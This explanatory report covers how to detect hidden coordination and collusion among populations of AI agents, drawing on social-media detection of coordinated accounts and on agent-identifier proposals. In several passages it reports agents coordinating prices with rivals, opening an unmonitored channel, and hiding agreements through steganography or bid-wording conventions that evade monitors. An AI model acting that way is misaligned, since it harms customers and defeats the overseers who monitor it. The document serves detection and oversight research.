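# Detecting hidden coordination across populations of deployed AI agents

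## What counts as hidden coordination among AI agents, and why can monitors of single agents miss it?

Companies and private users now run large numbers of AI agents, and some of these agents may come to act together in ways that nobody authorised. Each agent may still seem to be doing its job when viewed on its own. To detect such coordination, researchers propose giving agents identifiers, logging what they do, and searching the records of many agents together for patterns that no single record shows. This resembles older problems: antitrust officials look for cartels in bidding data, and social media platforms look for groups of accounts that pose as unrelated people.

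An AI agent is a language-model system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, with limited supervision. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes how an agent works as a loop. The model plans a step, the software around the model carries it out, for example by running a program or placing a bid, and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next step. Many copies of one design can run at once, and each has its own context and behaves as a separate agent. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, and its deployer is the organisation that runs it. These can differ. If a builder rents a bidding agent from a software supplier, the builder is the principal, the supplier may be the deployer, and a third company may have developed the model.

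Agents often work together with full permission. A coding agent splits a job among worker agents that run in parallel. In customer service, a router agent passes a question to a specialist agent, along with everything the customer has written. Two colleagues' assistants interact through a shared calendar or document. When Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026, they found that organisations rarely connected agents by design in other ways, though they expect to do so more. An alarm triggered by every message between agents would therefore mostly flag agents doing what their deployers set them up to do.

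### Coordination, hidden coordination and collusion

Coordination is dependence between agents' actions that arises from contact, a shared instruction or a shared convention. Agents that respond alike only because they face similar circumstances are not coordinating. Coordination is hidden if the people responsible for the agents, or affected by them, have not been told about it and cannot readily see it. Collusion is hidden coordination towards a goal that conflicts with the agents' assigned task or harms others. For example, two bidding agents collude if they agree between themselves which of them will win. Two scheduling agents that drift into a private shorthand for meeting times are coordinating in a hidden way, but this is not collusion unless somebody loses by it.

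*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) defines collusion differently. It starts from an earlier account by Foxabbott and colleagues, who wrote that people commonly take collusion to have three parts: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a mutual benefit at someone else's expense. Foxabbott and colleagues dropped secrecy and intention from their own definition because the harm is the same without them. Rose and colleagues also drop the benefit, because establishing that an agent benefits requires knowing what it values, and it is unclear whether language models have coherent preferences. Under their definition, a group of two or more agents colludes when its members have communicated, whether directly, through intermediaries or by watching one another's past actions, and then act in a way that an outside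 party, such as the platform's operator, considers harmful.

Rose and colleagues would have preferred to also require that the harmful act would not have happened without the communication. They leave this condition out of their working definition because a monitor usually cannot rerun events with the message removed. The definition therefore relies on correlation instead of causation. For example, if several agents exchange routine messages and then all misbehave because of the same faulty prompt, the definition can count them as colluding even though the messages did not cause the misbehavior.

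Secrecy may be irrelevant to the harm, but it matters a good deal for detection, since coordination in the open needs no detector.

### Why agents act alike

Similar behaviour has at least four possible sources, and a record of the behaviour alone may not tell them apart.

The simplest cause of similar behaviour among agents is a shared instruction from one operator. A company that gives five hundred customer-service agents the same script knows why they behave alike. This becomes hidden coordination when the operator passes the agents off as unrelated customers or voters. Platforms call the same practice coordinated inauthentic behaviour when people run the accounts.

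Agents can also coordinate by sending messages. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts a case that Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported in February 2026. In the company's simulated business, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to rival agents and later noted to itself that "my pricing coordination worked". The messages were in plain language, so anyone who read them could have found the coordination. Agents may instead use steganography, hiding one message inside another that looks ordinary, or open an unmonitored channel, as OpenAI agents did in a 2026 incident.

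Agents can coordinate without exchanging messages, through a shared convention or incentive. Reid and colleagues describe sellers' agents that independently learn that rivals match every price cut and often follow a price rise. Cutting prices then stops being profitable, and prices settle above the competitive level without any communication between the agents. Economists call this tacit collusion. Reid and colleagues cite some evidence of it outside the laboratory, from research on German petrol stations. In markets with two or three competitors, margins rose by about 36% after stations adopted pricing algorithms that had no explicit means of communicating, though those algorithms were not language models. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) rejects two objections from critics. The first is that the collusion seen in experiments with AI agents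 may be a product of stylised test markets, and may not last where there are many firms or conditions change quickly. The second is that tacit collusion among human sellers is often lawful. The paper replies that the law tolerates it on the assumption that it is hard to sustain, which may not hold for AI agents. A monitor must establish that the agents' behaviour is connected before the legal question arises.

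Agents that act alike may not be coordinating. They may share a model, prompt or task, or be responding to the same news event. Reid and colleagues imagine a market in which many shopping agents buy insurance or electricity for their users. One seller cuts its price slightly, and the whole population switches to it. Overwhelmed by demand, the seller raises its price again, and the population moves to the next seller. To the seller, this could look like an organised campaign, but no agent needs to know that the others exist. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) regard telling coordination from correlation as the fundamental difficulty in monitoring AI agents, since shared training data or similar architectures can produce false signs of a link.

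A convention is hard to distinguish from a common cause. One way to test for the difference is to change a single agent's behaviour and watch how the others respond. A seller's agent that holds its price only because its rivals hold theirs will respond when one of them starts cutting, whereas a shopping agent that picks the cheapest offer will keep doing so whatever the other shoppers do. Idowu and colleagues suggest similar audits, in which investigators replay an episode with the communication disturbed or partly removed and check whether the pattern persists. The two categories can still overlap, because agents built on the same model are also more likely to settle on the same convention.

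### A procurement auction

*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) gives an example in which competing firms send supplier agents to bid on a procurement platform. Some of the agents, each working for a different firm, agree in advance who will win each round and at what price.

Suppose three firms, A, B and C, bid for twelve similar road-repair contracts. A wins the first, B the second and C the third, and they keep winning in that order through the twelfth. Every bid comes with a plausible account of labour and materials, and the losing bids are high but not absurdly so. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Price Fixing, Bid Rigging, and Market Allocation Schemes*, a primer for buyers, calls this arrangement bid rotation and says that a strict rotation "defies the law of chance".

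How strongly it does so depends on the number of auctions. If the three firms are equally matched and each auction is independent of the last, there are 27 equally likely sequences of winners over three auctions. Each firm wins once in six of them, so a perfect rotation happens by chance 22% of the time. The chance falls to about 1 in 120 over six auctions and about 1 in 89,000 over twelve, even though no single auction looks suspicious on its own.

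A's deployer runs a monitor that can read everything A's agent wrote and did. It finds sensible bids and four wins in twelve, which is what an equal competitor should expect. The wins come at even intervals, but a firm that bids low whenever a crew comes free might show the same spacing, and the monitor cannot see who won the other eight contracts or what they bid. The deployer also has little reason to look harder because, as Reid and colleagues point out, the organisation that deploys a colluding agent typically gains from the collusion, while customers bear the cost.

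Even reading all three agents' messages might not show whether they are coordinating. The agents only need to convey which of three firms should win, which takes less than two bits of information per auction, and Ghanem notes that a convention about the wording of bids, their timing or the order of queries can carry that much. Agents may also never put the arrangement into words. In one of the test environments that Rose and colleagues used, where agents colluded without being told to, they stated the coordination in the transcripts of only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. The proportion could be very different in other environments, but this result shows that a search for incriminating sentences can find almost nothing.

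The rotation can have an innocent explanation. The 1 in 89,000 figure assumed that winning one contract has no effect on the next, which is unlikely for builders. If each winner is too busy to compete in the following auction, and the other two are then equally likely to win, a perfect rotation over twelve auctions has a chance of 1 in 1,024. If a job ties up the winner for the next two auctions, rotation is certain, even without any contact between the firms. The Justice Department's primer similarly warns that a firm may lawfully submit a high bid that it expects to lose, for instance because it is busy but wants to stay on the bidders' list. Indicators of collusion are a reason to investigate, but they are not proof by themselves.

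The agents could also use a less obvious scheme than a strict rotation, such as letting the last digits of the contract number decide the winner, so that the order of wins looks random. A monitor could not detect this from the sequence of winners. It would have to compare the bids and notice that two firms always bid high in the auctions where the third bids low. Like a strict rotation, this pattern can't be seen in any one firm's record.

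### What a population-level monitor needs

Population-level monitoring means analysing the records of many agents together to find patterns absent from each record alone. It requires a way to tell agents apart. If B and C are two names for one firm's agent, the platform has two bidders but believes it has three, so the calculation above starts from the wrong number. This is a serious worry with software because, as Idowu and colleagues observe, anyone can copy, slightly modify or restart an agent at almost no cost, so an agent with a suspicious history may return as a new one.

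The monitor must also have records of what the agents did. Idowu and colleagues want platforms to log messages between agents, with their times and routing; actions such as bids, prices and calls to other software; and what the agents read from or write to memory. The procurement platform would have all the bids, including the losing ones, and their arrival times. It would probably not have anything the supplier agents said to one another elsewhere.

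Monitoring also requires a rule for deciding when a pattern is unlikely without coordination. Rose and colleagues treat this as a statistical test on the whole group. The starting assumption is that no agents collude, and the alternative is that some subgroup of two or more does. The monitor rejects the starting assumption only if the records would be improbable under it. The threshold depends on what false positive rate (the share of innocent cases wrongly flagged) the people running the detector are willing to accept.

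When there is no prior indication of which agents might be colluding, a monitor has to consider a great many groups. Among n agents there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 subgroups of two or more, which is over a million for twenty agents. Checking so many groups can produce many false alarms. A platform with fifty suppliers has 19,600 possible trios. If every trio met in six auctions and the monitor flagged each perfect rotation, the 1 in 120 chance would produce about 160 flagged trios even if no suppliers were colluding. Over twelve auctions the expected number drops below one, provided the auctions are independent. A reliable picture of honest behaviour is therefore as important as having enough data, and Idowu and colleagues warn that for new uses of AI agents there may be no record of competitive behaviour to compare with.

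The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, a page on research the foundation wants to fund, describes collusion as a population-level phenomenon and includes methods for detecting undesirable or unanticipated coordination. The foundation wants these methods to work under partial observability, where the monitor sees only some of what the agents do, and under the constraints that come from having many principals. Ideally, they would also preserve privacy. In the auction, the platform sees bids but not the suppliers' private prompts, and each supplier sees its own agent but has commercial reasons to keep that agent's records from its rivals and the buyer.

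## How do platforms find coordinated accounts run by people, and how reliable are the results?

Since the late 2010s, social media platforms have looked for hidden coordination among accounts run by people. They compare the records of many accounts at once, as a monitor of AI agents would have to. Outside researchers have tested similar methods on networks that the platforms removed.

### How Facebook's policy developed

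The search for coordinated accounts intensified after the public learned that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, had used Facebook to try to influence the 2016 US presidential election. In July 2018, Facebook (2018) announced that it was removing 32 pages and accounts for coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Alex Stamos, then its chief security officer, said the company was acting without naming the group or country responsible. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 125 papers, traces the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" to that month and describes a surge of research after it.

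In a December 2018 video, Gleicher (2018), who led the team enforcing Facebook's policy on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, explained what the term meant and how it differed from "fake news". Facebook's first definition covered groups of pages or people working together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing, whether or not their posts are true. When Facebook removed two networks of Russian origin a month later, Gleicher (2019) wrote that the company had acted on the accounts' behaviour, not the content they posted. He added that the two networks used similar tactics but that Facebook had found no links between them.

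In October 2019, Facebook narrowed its definition of coordinated inauthentic behavior to several accounts, pages, groups or events working together to mislead people or Facebook, with fake accounts central to the operation. *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (Gleicher, 2019) reports that Facebook removed more than 50 networks over the previous year. Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) later added a purpose, describing the behavior as efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal.

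Facebook's parent company, Meta, has since dropped the condition about public debate. Its current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, defines inauthentic behaviour as complex deception by a network of inauthentic accounts or pages that the same person or people control. The policy reserves the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for particularly sophisticated cases, in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. The rules apply regardless of content or ideology, so a network that exists only to sell merchandise could now qualify.

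Meta's policy gives no minimum number of accounts and no standard of proof for common control. *Hoodwinked 2* (2020), a report by ISD, a research organisation that studies disinformation, called an earlier version "still somewhat cloaked in mystery". Later rewordings have made the prohibited conduct clearer, but outsiders still can't tell from the policy whether Meta would remove a given group of accounts.

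### Coordinated does not mean inauthentic

Coordination is a relationship between accounts, while an account is inauthentic if it misrepresents who runs it or what it is for. Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020) point out in *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* that either can occur without the other. Activists typically coordinate under their own names, and a person with one fake account may mislead people without coordinating with anyone.

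In June 2020, teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma, that they did not intend to use. The coordinated reservations misled the rally's organisers by inflating the expected attendance, and many seats stayed empty. But according to Mannocci and colleagues, Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated the campaign as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because the participants used no fake accounts and did not aim to mislead Facebook's users.

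Platforms must also judge whether coordinated accounts are harmful. Some participants in the Arab Spring protests hid their identities from their governments, which makes their coordination inauthentic but hardly harmful, while some hate groups organise openly. In 2021 Facebook added a separate rule against "coordinated social harm" for networks of mainly authentic users who organise to break its policies and cause harm. Platforms can also disagree about the same network. Google and Twitter classed Spamouflage, a propaganda campaign against Hong Kong's pro-democracy movement, as an influence or information operation. Reddit recognised that its posts were low-quality and one-sided but did not think they broke its rules.

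Researchers have had little success in automatically judging whether coordinated accounts are authentic. Nizzoli and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Vargas, Emami and Traynor tested network measures that earlier papers had reported as successful. In realistic settings, these measures could not distinguish inauthentic networks from activists and fans. The methods below therefore search for accounts that behave alike, and people decide why they do.

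### From shared items to a similarity network

In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) set out a general method that many later studies have adapted. They assume that authentic users act somewhat independently, and treat a surprising lack of independence as evidence of coordination.

An investigator starts by guessing what coordinated accounts would do, then chooses a behavioural trace that would reveal it. If the accounts are suspected of promoting a website, the trace might be the links each account shares. Other traces include images, hashtags, posting times and profile names. The investigator usually discards accounts with very little activity, because two accounts that have each posted one link could easily match by accident.

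The next step is to connect each account to the items it shared. This gives a bipartite network, in which every edge links an account to an item. Suppose account A shares items 1, 2, 3 and 4, account B shares 1, 2, 3 and 5, and account C shares 1, 6, 7 and 8.

A common way to compare two accounts is cosine similarity. Each account is represented by a list of numbers, with a 1 for every item it shared and a 0 for every other item. The investigator multiplies the two lists item by item, adds the products, and divides the sum by the product of the lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squares. The result is 0 if the accounts have no items in common and 1 if they shared exactly the same items. Accounts A, B and C each shared four items, so each list has length 2. A and B have three items in common, so their similarity is 3/(2 × 2), or 0.75. A and C have one item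 in common, so theirs is 0.25.

However, all three accounts shared item 1. If it is a link to the day's biggest news story, sharing it is almost no evidence that A and C know each other. Researchers correct for this with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a weighting scheme from document search. It multiplies the number of times an account shared an item by the logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that shared it. Here, each account shared each of its items once, so the weight is ln(3/number of sharers).

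| Item | Accounts that shared it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | A, B | 0.41 each |
| 4 | A | 1.10 |
| 5 | B | 1.10 |
| 6, 7 and 8 | C | 1.10 each |

Item 1 now has a weight of 0, so the similarity between A and C falls to 0. For A and B, the two remaining shared items contribute 2 × 0.405² = 0.329. The squared length of each list is 0.329 + 1.099² = 1.536. Their similarity is 0.329/1.536, or 0.21.

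The similarity between A and B falls so far, even though three of their four items match, because there are only three accounts. An item that two of three accounts share is not rare, so most of the weight goes to the items that only A or only B shared. The result would be different if the same accounts belonged to a population of 1,000, in which 500 accounts shared item 1 and no account outside the three shared any of their other items. The similarity between A and B would then be 0.62, and that between A and C would be 0.004. The weighting works best in large populations, where an item that only two accounts share is rare.

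The investigator then projects the bipartite network onto the accounts by removing the items and drawing an edge between any two accounts whose similarity is above zero. Each edge's weight is the similarity between its two accounts. In the three-account example, the resulting similarity network has one edge, between A and B.

In a study of the 2019 Hong Kong protests, Pacheco and colleagues compared accounts by the images they tweeted. Instead of cosine similarity, they used the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of images both accounts shared divided by the number that either shared. Twitter gave every uploaded image a new address, so the researchers could not match images by link. They reduced each image to a list of 384 numbers describing its colours, and treated images with identical lists as the same image.

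### Which similarities count

In a large data set, most accounts resemble some others a little. Pacheco and colleagues therefore delete the weaker edges, for instance by keeping only those in a top percentile, and treat the groups of accounts that remain connected as clusters. A strict cut-off reduces false positives but misses more coordinated accounts. Two accounts in a cluster may not resemble each other, because they may be connected only through other accounts. The researchers recommend inspecting the clusters by hand.

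Some traces are suspicious enough to need no cut-off. A Twitter account kept a permanent identification number, but its owner could change its handle, the name others used to address it, and another account could then take the old one. Pacheco and colleagues linked accounts that had used the same handle at different times. They found 7,879 such accounts. The largest connected group had 722 accounts sharing 181 handles. In another group, six accounts shared seven handles. Some supported Donald Trump and others opposed him, and the group seemed to be soliciting political donations from both sides. Changing a handle is not suspicious by itself, so this pattern, like bid rotation, can be seen only by comparing records across accounts.

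Nizzoli and colleagues object to a single cut-off because coordination is a matter of degree, and they see no theoretical reason to choose one value over another. They studied 11 million tweets by 1.2 million users from the month before the 2019 UK general election. They applied a statistical filter that does not favour any particular level of similarity, then raised the threshold in small steps and looked for communities at each step. Accounts that stay connected at higher thresholds are more strongly coordinated. This lets an investigator see, for example, whether a loose community of party supporters contains a tight core.

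In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) apply the cut-off to accounts, deleting those that are not central to the network rather than deleting weak edges. They call this node pruning. They measure how central an account is with eigenvector centrality, which gives an account a high score if it has edges to many other high-scoring accounts.

Suppose two friends with unusual tastes share nearly all the same links, giving them a similarity of 0.9, but resemble nobody else. Fifty other accounts promote one website but vary their remaining posts, so any two of them have a similarity of only 0.3. An edge threshold of 0.5 keeps the friends and removes the fifty accounts. Pruning by centrality, with edge weights ignored, does the opposite, because each of the fifty is connected to forty-nine others. Since a campaign usually needs many accounts, resembling many others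 may be a better sign of one than closely resembling a single account.

### Tests on accounts that Twitter removed

Early studies had no independent record of which accounts were coordinated, so nobody could calculate how often the methods were right. This changed when Twitter began publishing data on information operations, which it defined in 2018 as manipulation it could reliably attribute to people linked to a state.

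Luceri and colleagues used this archive to test five behavioural traces: retweeting the same tweets, sharing the same links, using the same hashtags in the same order, retweeting the same users very quickly, and posting similar text. Their data contained about 49 million tweets from 9,663 accounts in operations that Twitter attributed to China, Cuba, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, Iran, Russia, and Venezuela. They compared these accounts with about 159,000 control accounts that had tweeted with the same hashtags in the same periods.

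The researchers first tested edge filtering with thresholds from earlier papers. They measured performance by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen operation account above a randomly chosen control account. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With the earlier thresholds, the average AUCs for the five traces ranged from 0.47 to 0.61, so several were barely better than guessing. Tuning the thresholds on the labelled data raised the averages only to between 0.52 and 0.72.

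Node pruning raised precision, the share of flagged accounts that belonged to an operation, by an average of 0.42 compared with edge filtering. Recall, the share of operation accounts that it flagged, stayed about the same.

No single trace worked everywhere. The table shows the percentage of operation accounts that appear in the similarity networks built from three of the five traces, and in a fused network that connects two accounts if any of the five traces connects them. An account that does not appear has no detectable similarity to any other, so it cannot be found at any threshold.

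| Operation | Quick retweets | Same retweets | Same links | All five traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 12% | 58% | 77% | 84% |
| Cuba | 71% | 94% | 44% | 97% |
| Egypt and UAE | 11% | 76% | 89% | 96% |
| Iran | 22% | 62% | 61% | 87% |
| Russia | 34% | 59% | 94% | 97% |
| Venezuela | 61% | 85% | 91% | 96% |

A detector that looked only at shared links could not have found more than half of the Cuban accounts. With node pruning, the fused network had an average AUC of 0.83. At a strict setting, its precision exceeded 99%, but its average AUC was only guaranteed to stay above 0.70.

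The researchers also trained a classifier on the labelled accounts. They converted each account's position in the fused network into a list of 128 numbers, and the classifier learned which positions were typical of operations. Precision averaged 0.96 when each country had its own network. When all the operations were in one network, precision was 0.95 and recall was 0.70, so the classifier missed about three in ten operation accounts.

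These results are good partly because the researchers divided the accounts at random into training and test groups, so members of one operation could fall into both. A classifier that does well on this test can find more members of an operation in its training data, which is easier than finding a new operation. In a harder test, they trained the classifier on accounts active in earlier years and used it to identify accounts that joined operations later. Precision was still nearly perfect, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.70 once the training data reached 2017. But the later accounts still came from the same six sets of operations.

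The researchers also had an average of about 5,100 tweets from each operation account, but only about 80 from each control account. An account with thousands of tweets has far more chances to match another account than one with 80, whether or not it is coordinating. Luceri and colleagues acknowledge that such differences in activity could make the control users form separate networks for reasons unrelated to coordination. The test does not show how much of the detector's accuracy comes from this difference in tweet counts.

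### Time, several traces and a different platform

Luceri and colleagues left synchronised posting out of their Twitter tests because it had done little to identify operation accounts, even though it seems an obvious sign of coordination. One problem is deciding what counts as simultaneous. Operators can evade a detector that looks for posts within ten seconds of each other by waiting eleven seconds between posts.

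*Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed time window with a weight that declines gradually. When two accounts use the same item a time Δt apart, the match adds e^(−βΔt)/(n − 1) to the edge between them, where n is the number of accounts that used the item and β sets how quickly the weight declines. Suppose 11 accounts use a hashtag and β is 0.1 per minute. A match adds 0.09 if two accounts post the hashtag one minute apart, but only about 0.0002 if they post it an hour apart. If only those two accounts used the hashtag, a one-minute gap would add 0.90. Repeated matches add up, so accounts that regularly use the same items soon after each other can still stand out if their gaps are longer.

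Iannucci and colleagues also keep each kind of action in a separate layer of the network instead of merging them, partly because operators could hide in a merged network through many irrelevant actions, such as liking or following random accounts. Each layer has its own β because a retweet tends to follow its source faster than a hashtag spreads. They set β to the value that divides the layer most clearly into communities, so the method needs no labelled examples.

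On 26 labelled data sets, their four-layer method had the best average rank (3.12) of 20 methods for weighted precision. The researchers devised this measure, which rewards large clusters with a high proportion of truly coordinated accounts. A simpler method that looked for accounts mentioning the same users at about the same time ranked close behind at 3.38, and did better than the four-layer method when the researchers averaged over all six of their measures. The four-layer method's best clusters were precise but often small, perhaps because combining layers broke up some groups. The extra complexity mostly helps an investigator who doesn't know in advance which trace the operators will leave.

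Traces that reveal coordination on one platform may not reveal it on another. TikTok has few visible reposts, and much of what people say is in the video itself. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025) analysed 793,000 videos about the 2024 US presidential election, posted by 238,000 users in August and September of that year. They compared hashtag sequences, linked websites, posting times and transcripts, along with features peculiar to TikTok, such as "duets", which show a user's video beside somebody else's.

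For August, the hashtag trace found a group of 68 accounts in which every pair had the maximum similarity of 1. Their usernames began with the same presidential candidate's name, their videos carried the same watermark, and they posted one after another, less than five minutes apart. Comparing the websites that accounts linked to revealed a second group, which advertised a film about another candidate. Posting times, which had been of little use on Twitter, revealed more members of that group, including some who never posted the link. They also revealed accounts selling both Republican and Democratic merchandise.

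The researchers found no suspicious groups through duets or transcripts. Replies produced a cluster, but its members did not post at the same times or repeat each other's material. They were committed partisans who often argued with the other side. The same kind of calculation had picked out both these partisans and the groups with matching watermarks, so the researchers had to look at the accounts to tell them apart.

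### Labels, thresholds and common causes

The Twitter tests counted an account as part of an operation if Twitter had said it was, so their accuracy figures are only as reliable as Twitter's labels. Luceri and colleagues note that Twitter's own methods are opaque. If Twitter found some of these accounts through their matching retweets, a detector based on matching retweets would be marked correct for finding them the same way. Accounts from an operation that Twitter missed could be among the controls, and a detector would then be marked wrong for flagging them. The labelled examples also leave out operations that nobody has found, which may be the ones that took most care not to look alike.

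The TikTok study had no labels, so its precision and recall are unknown. TikTok had removed only a small fraction of the accounts the researchers found suspicious. The researchers take this as a sign of weak enforcement, which is reasonable given the matching watermarks and usernames. But TikTok may have had private evidence that some of these accounts belonged to separate enthusiasts, or it may have decided that they broke no rule. Outside researchers can't tell which explanation is correct.

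Another problem is that a percentile cut-off always keeps some accounts, even if no one is coordinating. The TikTok study often kept accounts above the 98th percentile of centrality, or about 2% of the accounts in a network. The group of 68 is convincing because of the evidence the researchers found after the cut-off.

Loru, Cinelli and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of coordinated behavior on toxicity*, show how much can depend on this choice. They used the method of Nizzoli and colleagues to give 10,782 of the most active retweeters in the UK election data a coordination score between 0 and 1. They classified accounts as coordinated if they scored above the median of about 0.8, which put 5,450 accounts in the coordinated group. A median cutoff always selects about half the accounts, so this figure is not an estimate of how many people were coordinating.

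Loru and colleagues checked the list and judged 12 accounts to be false positives, including the official accounts of the Labour and Conservative parties, BBC News and ITV News. They suggest that other users had synchronised with these accounts or that the accounts had coordinated among themselves. The researchers could recognise these accounts because they were famous, but an unknown party supporter who retweeted everything Labour posted would probably have stayed on the list. In the same data, coordinated users generally spread less toxic material than other users, so a high score was not a sign of abuse either.

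The most serious difficulty is that people who support the same party, follow the same football club or react to the same disaster will share the same links and hashtags at about the same time without coordinating. TF-IDF removes some of the resulting similarity by discounting popular items, but it cannot discount an item that is rare in the whole population and popular in one community. For example, a link to a small union's strike fund may be shared by only a few hundred accounts, most of them belonging to members who found it independently in the union's newsletter. Mannocci and colleagues observe that the field still lacks well-defined null models, which are statistical descriptions of how accounts would behave if they were not coordinating. Without one, an investigator can measure how similar two accounts are but cannot tell how likely that similarity would be without coordination.

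A dispute about cooperation between governments shows how a comparison group can change the conclusion. Wang and colleagues combined the accounts in each state's known operations, mapped the retweets, replies and mentions between states, and reported intentional, strategic interaction among thirteen states. In *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) repeated the investigation with data on 26 campaigns from 16 countries and added a comparison group of ordinary users who discussed the same topics in the same periods.

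At first, their combined maps also seemed to show cooperation. The accounts of Egypt and the United Arab Emirates appeared connected to Qatar's, and Russia, China and Iran shared many of the same items. The researchers then compared individual accounts. For retweets and replies, they took the fraction of an account's activity directed at another state's operation and multiplied it by the number of those interactions divided by the operation's total posts. An account that directs 10 of its 20 retweets at an operation with 100 posts scores 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. One that directs 10 of its 1,000 retweets at an operation with 10,000 posts scores 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.00001. This keeps accounts and operations from looking suspicious only because they are very active or very large.

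Pantè and colleagues ran 197 tests of whether operation accounts from two states were more closely connected than ordinary users who discussed the same subjects. None was statistically significant. For the pairing of Egypt and the UAE with Qatar, the p-values were 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies, which means that differences at least as large would be common without any special connection. They list only nine comparisons in which the operation accounts were more closely connected than the ordinary users by any margin.

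The similarity in the combined maps was therefore no evidence that the states cooperated. Even though every account in the study's operation group belonged to a real campaign that a platform had already exposed, similarity could not show that one campaign was working with another. The states may still have cooperated, since some of the groups were small, with only 11 accounts for Bangladesh and 29 for Qatar, and governments could agree on a strategy without leaving any of these traces.

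### What only the platforms can see

A platform has records that could answer some of these questions. When somebody opens an account, the platform may record their email address, phone number, device and network address. It also sees later logins and private connections between accounts, and has payment details if the person buys advertising. Outside researchers usually see only public posts and profiles.

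These records help show who controls the accounts, which is central to Meta's definition of inauthentic behaviour. Two hundred accounts that post the same link may belong to two hundred different supporters, but that is much harder to believe if they all log in from one phone or a single bank card pays for their advertisements. The records can also connect accounts whose posts have nothing in common.

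Evidence of common control also has limits. Many unrelated people at a university, in an office or on a mobile network may share a network address, and family members may share a computer or a card. Careful operators hide their links by using separate phones and routing their connections through other countries. The evidence also may not show who ordered the campaign. In July 2018 Facebook had enough evidence to remove 32 pages and accounts, but was not prepared to say who was behind them.

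Researchers also depend on the platforms for public data, and their access has become less reliable. Twitter released its first archive of information operations in October 2018, and the archive grew to more than 141 data sets from 21 countries. Universities could also search old tweets through a special interface, which other researchers used to assemble the control accounts in Luceri and colleagues' study. In 2023, under new ownership, Twitter ended free access to its data interfaces and closed the programme for academics. In August 2024, Meta shut down CrowdTangle, which researchers and journalists used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Researchers need Meta's approval to use the replacement, the Meta Content Library.

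The 2024 election study used third-party tools as well as TikTok's research interface, and could not investigate reposts partly because the interface gave little access to them. Iannucci and colleagues warn that the available data sets often cover one known kind of operation or draw too heavily on one platform, which can distort the methods and their evaluation. The European Union's Digital Services Act also lets approved researchers request non-public data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. The detailed procedures for these requests took effect in October 2025.

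## What would agent identifiers make possible?

A platform can connect accounts that share a phone, a bank card or a network address. Connecting AI agents is harder, because many agents working for different people may reach a website through one company's servers and look identical to the site. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching an identifier to an agent's actions so that others would know they are dealing with an AI agent, and possibly which one. It treats identifiers as one of three complementary measures, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. One use it suggests is finding collusion. A monitor could use identifiers to track which agents interact, and raise a flag if a measure of their joint behaviour, such as the correlation between their price changes, passes a threshold.

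Two later papers with overlapping authors develop the proposal. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes what an identifier might contain and how a deployer could issue it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds ways to tie an agent to a person or company.

### What an identifier contains

The simplest identifier shows only that some AI agent is involved. A deployer could put it in the header of each web request. That would satisfy a rule requiring agents to disclose that they are not human, but an investigator needs an identifier that distinguishes one agent from another.

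In *IDs for AI Systems*, an ID consists of a unique string of characters and a set of attributes. In the paper's basic design, the string names the system and then the instance, which is roughly one chat session with its own user and history. Two running copies of a shopping assistant might have the strings "shopper7:0481" and "shopper7:0482". The attributes could include a description of the system, its test results, a list of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

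The deployer is the obvious issuer of agent IDs, because it starts the instances and can see their inputs and outputs. It would have to decide when an agent counts as new. The paper suggests that a saved session should keep its ID when the user reopens it, so that past incidents stay linked to it. If a user asks for a second answer and continues both conversations, each branch should get its own ID, with a link to the original.

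These links matter most when one agent creates others. Suppose a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and it creates sub-agents at several deployers to make them. If the telephone company records each caller's ID, the police can follow the links from a single call back to the original agent and its user. The police might identify the user anyway by tracing network addresses, so in this case IDs may only save time. A user can break the link by copying the text of one session into a new one by hand. To catch this, a deployer would have to compare what the same user typed into different sessions, which is more invasive.

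### What each label lets a monitor count

Suppose a shop offers a discounted phone, limited to one per customer. Within ten minutes, 500 new accounts order one, all following the same steps at the same pace. The accounts may belong to 500 customers who each asked an assistant to find a cheap phone, or to a reseller running 500 agents under different names.

How well the shop can tell these cases apart depends on what the identifiers refer to. The table shows how many different labels the shop would count if all the agents used the same model and deployer.

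| What the label identifies | 500 customers with one agent each | One customer with 500 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 1 |
| Deployer | 1 | 1 |
| Running instance | 500 | 500 |
| Principal | 500 | 1 |

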